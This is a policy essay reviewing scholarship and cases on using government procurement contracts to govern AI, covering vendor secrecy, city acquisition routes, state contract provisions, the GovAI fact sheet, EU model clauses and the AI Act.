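*The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor, starts with the problem that vendors' secrecy creates for officials. An agency may have to explain a decision to a judge or the person affected, while the company that built the software claims its method is a trade secret. The essay cites a Texas school district that used a private company's secret scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check their scores.

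Coglianese and Ben Dor want agencies to settle disclosure terms before they sign a contract. The contract can require the vendor to waive part of its trade secret protection, so that the agency can check the software for errors and bias and the people affected can learn what information it uses. An agency can tailor these terms to each use of AI and adapt them as the technology changes, which is much harder to do with a statute.

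Government purchasing standards may also spread to private customers. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, call these standards a form of "soft law", because a company that sells to both governments and businesses may find it cheaper to follow the same practices for everyone. They cite data encryption and energy-efficient buildings, where government contracts encouraged private companies to adopt the same standards. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) makes a similar point about the Pentagon, whose requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

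Fingerprint software from the federal identity card program did reach other customers, so purchasing terms can spread beyond the government. They are less likely to spread if a vendor can cheaply make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic does. Ben Dor and Coglianese make a more modest and safer claim, that better contracts would be worthwhile even if they improved only the public sector, because the state has so much power over people's lives.

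David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, proposes adding conditions at every stage of a purchase. He summarizes his plan in The Regulatory Review's *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022). Agencies would assess a system's risks before inviting bids, then ask bidders about those risks. They could make awards conditional on meeting standards from a body such as NIST and reject vendors that refuse an independent audit.

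In *Acquiring Ethical AI*, Rubenstein (2021) doesn't offer purchasing as a replacement for law. He wants the law to require the risk assessments, and he accepts that procurement law will not solve every problem with government AI. He also concedes that an agency gets very limited data rights when it buys a commercial product off the shelf, which may leave it unable to meet its legal or practical needs later. This is a large concession because many agencies buy AI this way.

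### Buying as policymaking

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, of the University of California, Berkeley, think agencies should not treat these systems as ordinary purchases. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), they argue that whoever designs a machine learning system makes policy by choosing what it predicts, which data it learns from and how staff will use the results. The designer also decides how to weigh false positives against misses and where to set confidence thresholds, and agencies usually have no say in any of these choices.

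Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithms and substantial detail about how they were developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

Wisconsin seems to have let a vendor decide how COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, would treat gender. A defendant named Loomis challenged the software's use in his sentencing, partly because of how it might treat gender. The case reached the state's supreme court, which prohibits the use of gender as a sentencing factor, but the courts could not establish how the software took it into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had discussed the question.

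If a federal agency set an accuracy threshold by regulation, it would generally have to publish a proposal, accept comments and give reasons, and a court could strike down an arbitrary decision. Federal law exempts contracts from the general comment requirement, usually only a losing bidder can challenge an award, and the people assessed with the software have no formal role.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to follow the procedures of administrative law when a design choice makes policy. Agencies would get advice from a shared team of government technologists, assess the system's impact and involve the public. Agencies would also prefer "contestable" systems, which expose the values built into them and let staff question and adjust the results.

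The obvious objection is delay, since no agency could hold a public consultation on every software update. Mulligan and Bamberger would reserve the procedure for substantive choices, but officials would have to decide which choices qualify. Some clearly do, such as setting the match threshold for UK police searches, which police chiefs raised and then lowered again in 2024 without telling the public.

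Public comment doesn't guarantee a stricter rule. GSA asked for comments on its AI clause twice, and companies used the opportunity to narrow it considerably. But civil liberties groups could comment too, which they could not have done if GSA had negotiated the same terms privately with each vendor.

### Can a purchasing office regulate its own department?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, calls faith in responsible AI purchasing a "regulatory hallucination", meaning it sounds plausible but is wrong. He writes mainly about the UK, but Orla Lynskey thinks the logic applies elsewhere. She explains his argument in a 2024 review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work.

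A purchasing office normally works for the department that wants the software. To govern by contract, it must restrain that department as well as the vendor, and an office inside a welfare ministry will find it hard to refuse what the ministry wants. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Regulating Public and Private Interactions in Public Sector Digitalisation through Procurement*, describes this as a conflict between the office's roles as agent and gatekeeper. Once the contract is awarded, the department and the vendor can also change how the system runs without involving the purchasing office.

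Sanchez-Graells also doubts that the government really writes the rules. Principles such as fairness and safety are too general to settle what goes in a contract, so officials without detailed public guidance turn to industry standards or to the vendor. He concludes in *Implementation Challenges for the Procurement Act 2023* that vendors have the "upper hand in setting contractual benchmarks" and control the self-assessments that follow.

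The UK police case supports his view of the buyer. The police themselves wanted the lower match threshold, so a contract between them and Cognitec would have been a weak safeguard. His point about benchmarks fits fraud detectors and chatbots, for which a buyer may have no independent test to cite, much better than face recognition, for which buyers can use NIST's independent tests.

Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent regulator for AI in the public sector. It would set mandatory requirements, certify standards and authorize systems before departments could use them. The body the Home Office proposed in November 2026 would be a small step in this direction, covering only law enforcement's use of biometrics. A new regulator would need its own technical staff, or it could come to depend on vendors' information as much as purchasing offices do.

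### When the government is the one to restrain

In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University who specializes in procurement law, examines contracts that are supposed to limit what the government does with AI. One is the agreement that OpenAI announced hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons to existing laws and policies. After a public backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used social media to announce new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

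Part of Tillipman's objection is that the government decides what is lawful when it uses the model, and a vendor that disagrees can usually dispute the decision only afterwards. Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor normally has to keep working and seek money later. Many military AI deals seem to be "other transactions", agreements outside the FAR in which the vendor has only the dispute rights it negotiated. The vendor might be able to end the agreement, but only after the use it objected to has happened.

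Tillipman also objects that a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it without public debate. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amendment, for example, might exclude information about Americans that the model produces while doing another task. She thinks Congress and the courts should decide such questions.

A vendor can sometimes enforce a limit through technology instead. OpenAI says that the model runs only in the cloud and that the company keeps control of access, monitoring and enforcement. Tillipman agrees that this control may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because it can act before harm occurs. It is unclear, however, whether OpenAI may block a lawful use.

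Her point about late remedies matters less for an accuracy requirement, because a buyer can test a product and reject it before anyone relies on it. It still applies to faults that appear after acceptance, when buyers seldom use the remedies they have. In a separate paper on the dispute, Tillipman (2026) concludes that the more important failure is the government's inability to get adequate transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI commercially. Rubenstein largely agrees, although he is more hopeful about reform.

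### AI that cities never put out to bid

Most proposals for better AI purchasing concern the solicitation and the contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examines how cities actually acquire AI. The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology or innovation departments. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where available.

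They concluded that cities most often acquire AI without a competitive solicitation. The employees described several other routes.

| Route | How the city gets the AI | Why its conditions may not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | An employee pays with a government card | The price is below the limit for competitive bidding |
| Free service | An employee signs up for a tool such as ChatGPT | The city accepts the vendor's standard terms |
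| Donation | A company, foundation or university provides it | No payment triggers the usual checks |
| Another government's contract | The city adopts terms negotiated elsewhere | The city often doesn't renegotiate them |
| Software the city already has | The vendor adds AI features | The city signed the contract before the features existed |

Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, recount how the company Palantir gave the city of New Orleans predictive policing software, which police used to decide where to send officers. Because the city paid nothing, the deal avoided the usual city council debate and approval. Key officials and council members didn't know about it, and the public found out only in 2018.

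Cities use price limits to focus their checks on the riskiest purchases. This works reasonably well when the main risk is losing money, but a free AI tool can expose residents' data or influence a decision about them as easily as an expensive one. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5.

The finding that most AI arrives by these routes comes from employees' accounts, not from a count of purchases. The researchers recruited their small sample through personal contacts, and it skewed toward large cities. But the routes are well established, and staff in some cities said they couldn't see which tools their colleagues had bought.

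A city can close these gaps. One city sent everything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. Three had set up a separate AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which could also cover cheap and free tools. A review can stop a city from using a product, but if an employee has already accepted the vendor's standard terms, it gives the city no extra rights against the vendor.

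Cities that did negotiate often failed to get what they asked for. Vendors refused to provide accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on city data. When a vendor reported its performance, staff struggled to interpret it. One privacy specialist asked about a vendor's statistic, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" She and others wanted clear accuracy requirements, but under the existing guidance each city had to choose its own.

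Standards were easier to enforce where city staff could block a purchase. One technology director refused to buy a product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. She could refuse because city policy made the AI review compulsory and she had the power to reject the purchase. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

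### What state contracts require

State contracts contain few terms like those Coglianese and Rubenstein recommend. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Share of all provisions |
|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% |
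| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% |

These shares amount to about 200 transparency provisions and 90 on fairness and accountability, or an average of slightly less than one transparency provision per contract and fewer than one on fairness and accountability for every two contracts. A count is a crude measure, because one well-written audit clause can be more useful than ten vague ones. But Giulia Cusenza reached a similar conclusion in a paper for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), after examining state contracts for terms such as data access and acceptance testing. She calls procurement "a blunt regulatory instrument" and blames states' weak bargaining power, lack of information and reliance on generic templates.

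Michigan's unemployment agency is the most expensive example in Kim and Kesari's report. In 2013 it hired a company to build a benefits system with automated fraud detection, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people over the next two years. Kim and Kesari give the false positive rate as 93 percent, presumably meaning the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of honest claimants who were accused. The company's contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent performance audits. The state chose a replacement in 2022, at a projected $78 million over ten years, and Kim and Kesari found no such provisions in that contract either.

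A weak contract can affect many governments. In a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts, more than four in five came through a cooperative program in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt. The contracts in the collection lasted seven years on average. The same program could spread a good clause just as widely, so reformers may achieve the most by persuading the lead state's negotiators.

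### The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet

Local governments have tried to gain bargaining power by asking vendors the same questions. San José launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and by June 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies, according to Kim and Kesari. Sharma and Adler (2024) argue in *The Power of the Collective Purse* that cities too weak to impose conditions on AI vendors alone can do so together.

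The coalition's best-known template is a fact sheet that asks open-ended questions about a product, 23 in all, on topics including its training data, its performance and any independent evaluations. More than 300 public organizations and hundreds of vendors have used it. Some agencies include it in solicitations, while others use it only in early conversations.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied what vendors disclose by analyzing 39 completed fact sheets and interviewing 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Two reviewers scored each sheet on a three-point scale. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 sheets got the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score and only seven got the highest.

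Of the 39 fact sheets, 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Other fact sheets gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not compare products. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time needed to write reports.

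The vendors had understandable reasons for this. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets, and some vendors worried that competitors would learn their methods. Others had built their products on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. Many vendors, particularly small companies, also saw the fact sheet as a chance to advertise.

The coalition mainly checks whether a fact sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the document works best as the start of a conversation, and that agencies also need audits, pilots or tests. Kim and Kesari would make the fact sheet a condition of every award and renewal, under the rule "no test, no renewal". That might reduce blank answers, but a vendor could still fill in its own internal figures, so the agency or an independent laboratory would have to run the test.

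The coalition also offers cities a contract addendum that requires vendors to plan for AI incidents and fix them, and to give the city a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them. There is much less evidence of cities enforcing these terms than of cities adopting them.

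### The EU's model clauses

In March 2025, the EU published model contract clauses for buying AI. They cover explainability, auditing, human control and risk management, according to *Regulated public procurement*, an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Kim and Kesari describe the clauses as a proven template for US states. That description seems premature, since there is little public evidence of how many buyers use the clauses or whether anyone has enforced them against a vendor.

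In *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells doubts that the template clauses will be effective and notes that their scope is narrow. The clauses could save a small public body from drafting its own terms, but it would still need staff to choose the accuracy requirement and check whether the system meets it.

### What a law or a voluntary accord can add

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that sell high-risk AI, a category that includes many uses in policing and public benefits. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires the company to declare in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. Like the US federal rules on buying AI, the Act sets no percentage. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until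 as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and benefits.

Six large technology companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have made voluntary commitments under an accord signed at the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

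| | Purchase contract | EU AI Act's high-risk duties | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | The vendor that signs | Every company selling high-risk AI in the EU | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Main demand | Any score the parties agree on | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared by the company | Safety teams and outside auditors |
| Who can enforce it | The buyer | Public regulators | Nobody, unless another law applies |

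The AI Act can apply to a company that never sells to a government. It also covers products companies give away, so donating a product, as Palantir did in New Orleans, would not by itself exempt a company from the Act's duties. Regulators can fine a company or order it to take a product off the market, whereas a buyer can only keep the product out of its own operations.

The accord's auditors may be able to examine how a company manages risk across all its products, which few buyers could demand. But the accord is voluntary, so the government cannot enforce it as it could a law. It also leaves out the specialist companies that sell most of the face recognition and gunshot detection software police use.

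A contract can be far more specific than either. It can cap both kinds of error, as measured on the agency's own data, and let the agency withhold payment if the system falls short. An agency can do this within months, without waiting for European lawmakers to agree on a date.

In *Privatised border regulation, AI, MigTech and public procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that the AI Act leads back to regulation by contract and exposes the public sector to capture by industry. That risk is real where a company chooses how to measure its product's accuracy. Once the Act's duties apply, though, a buyer could write the vendor's declared accuracy figure into the contract and test the product on its own data. If the product falls short, the buyer can demand a repair or refund and report the result to the regulator, which can investigate on behalf of the vendor's other customers.
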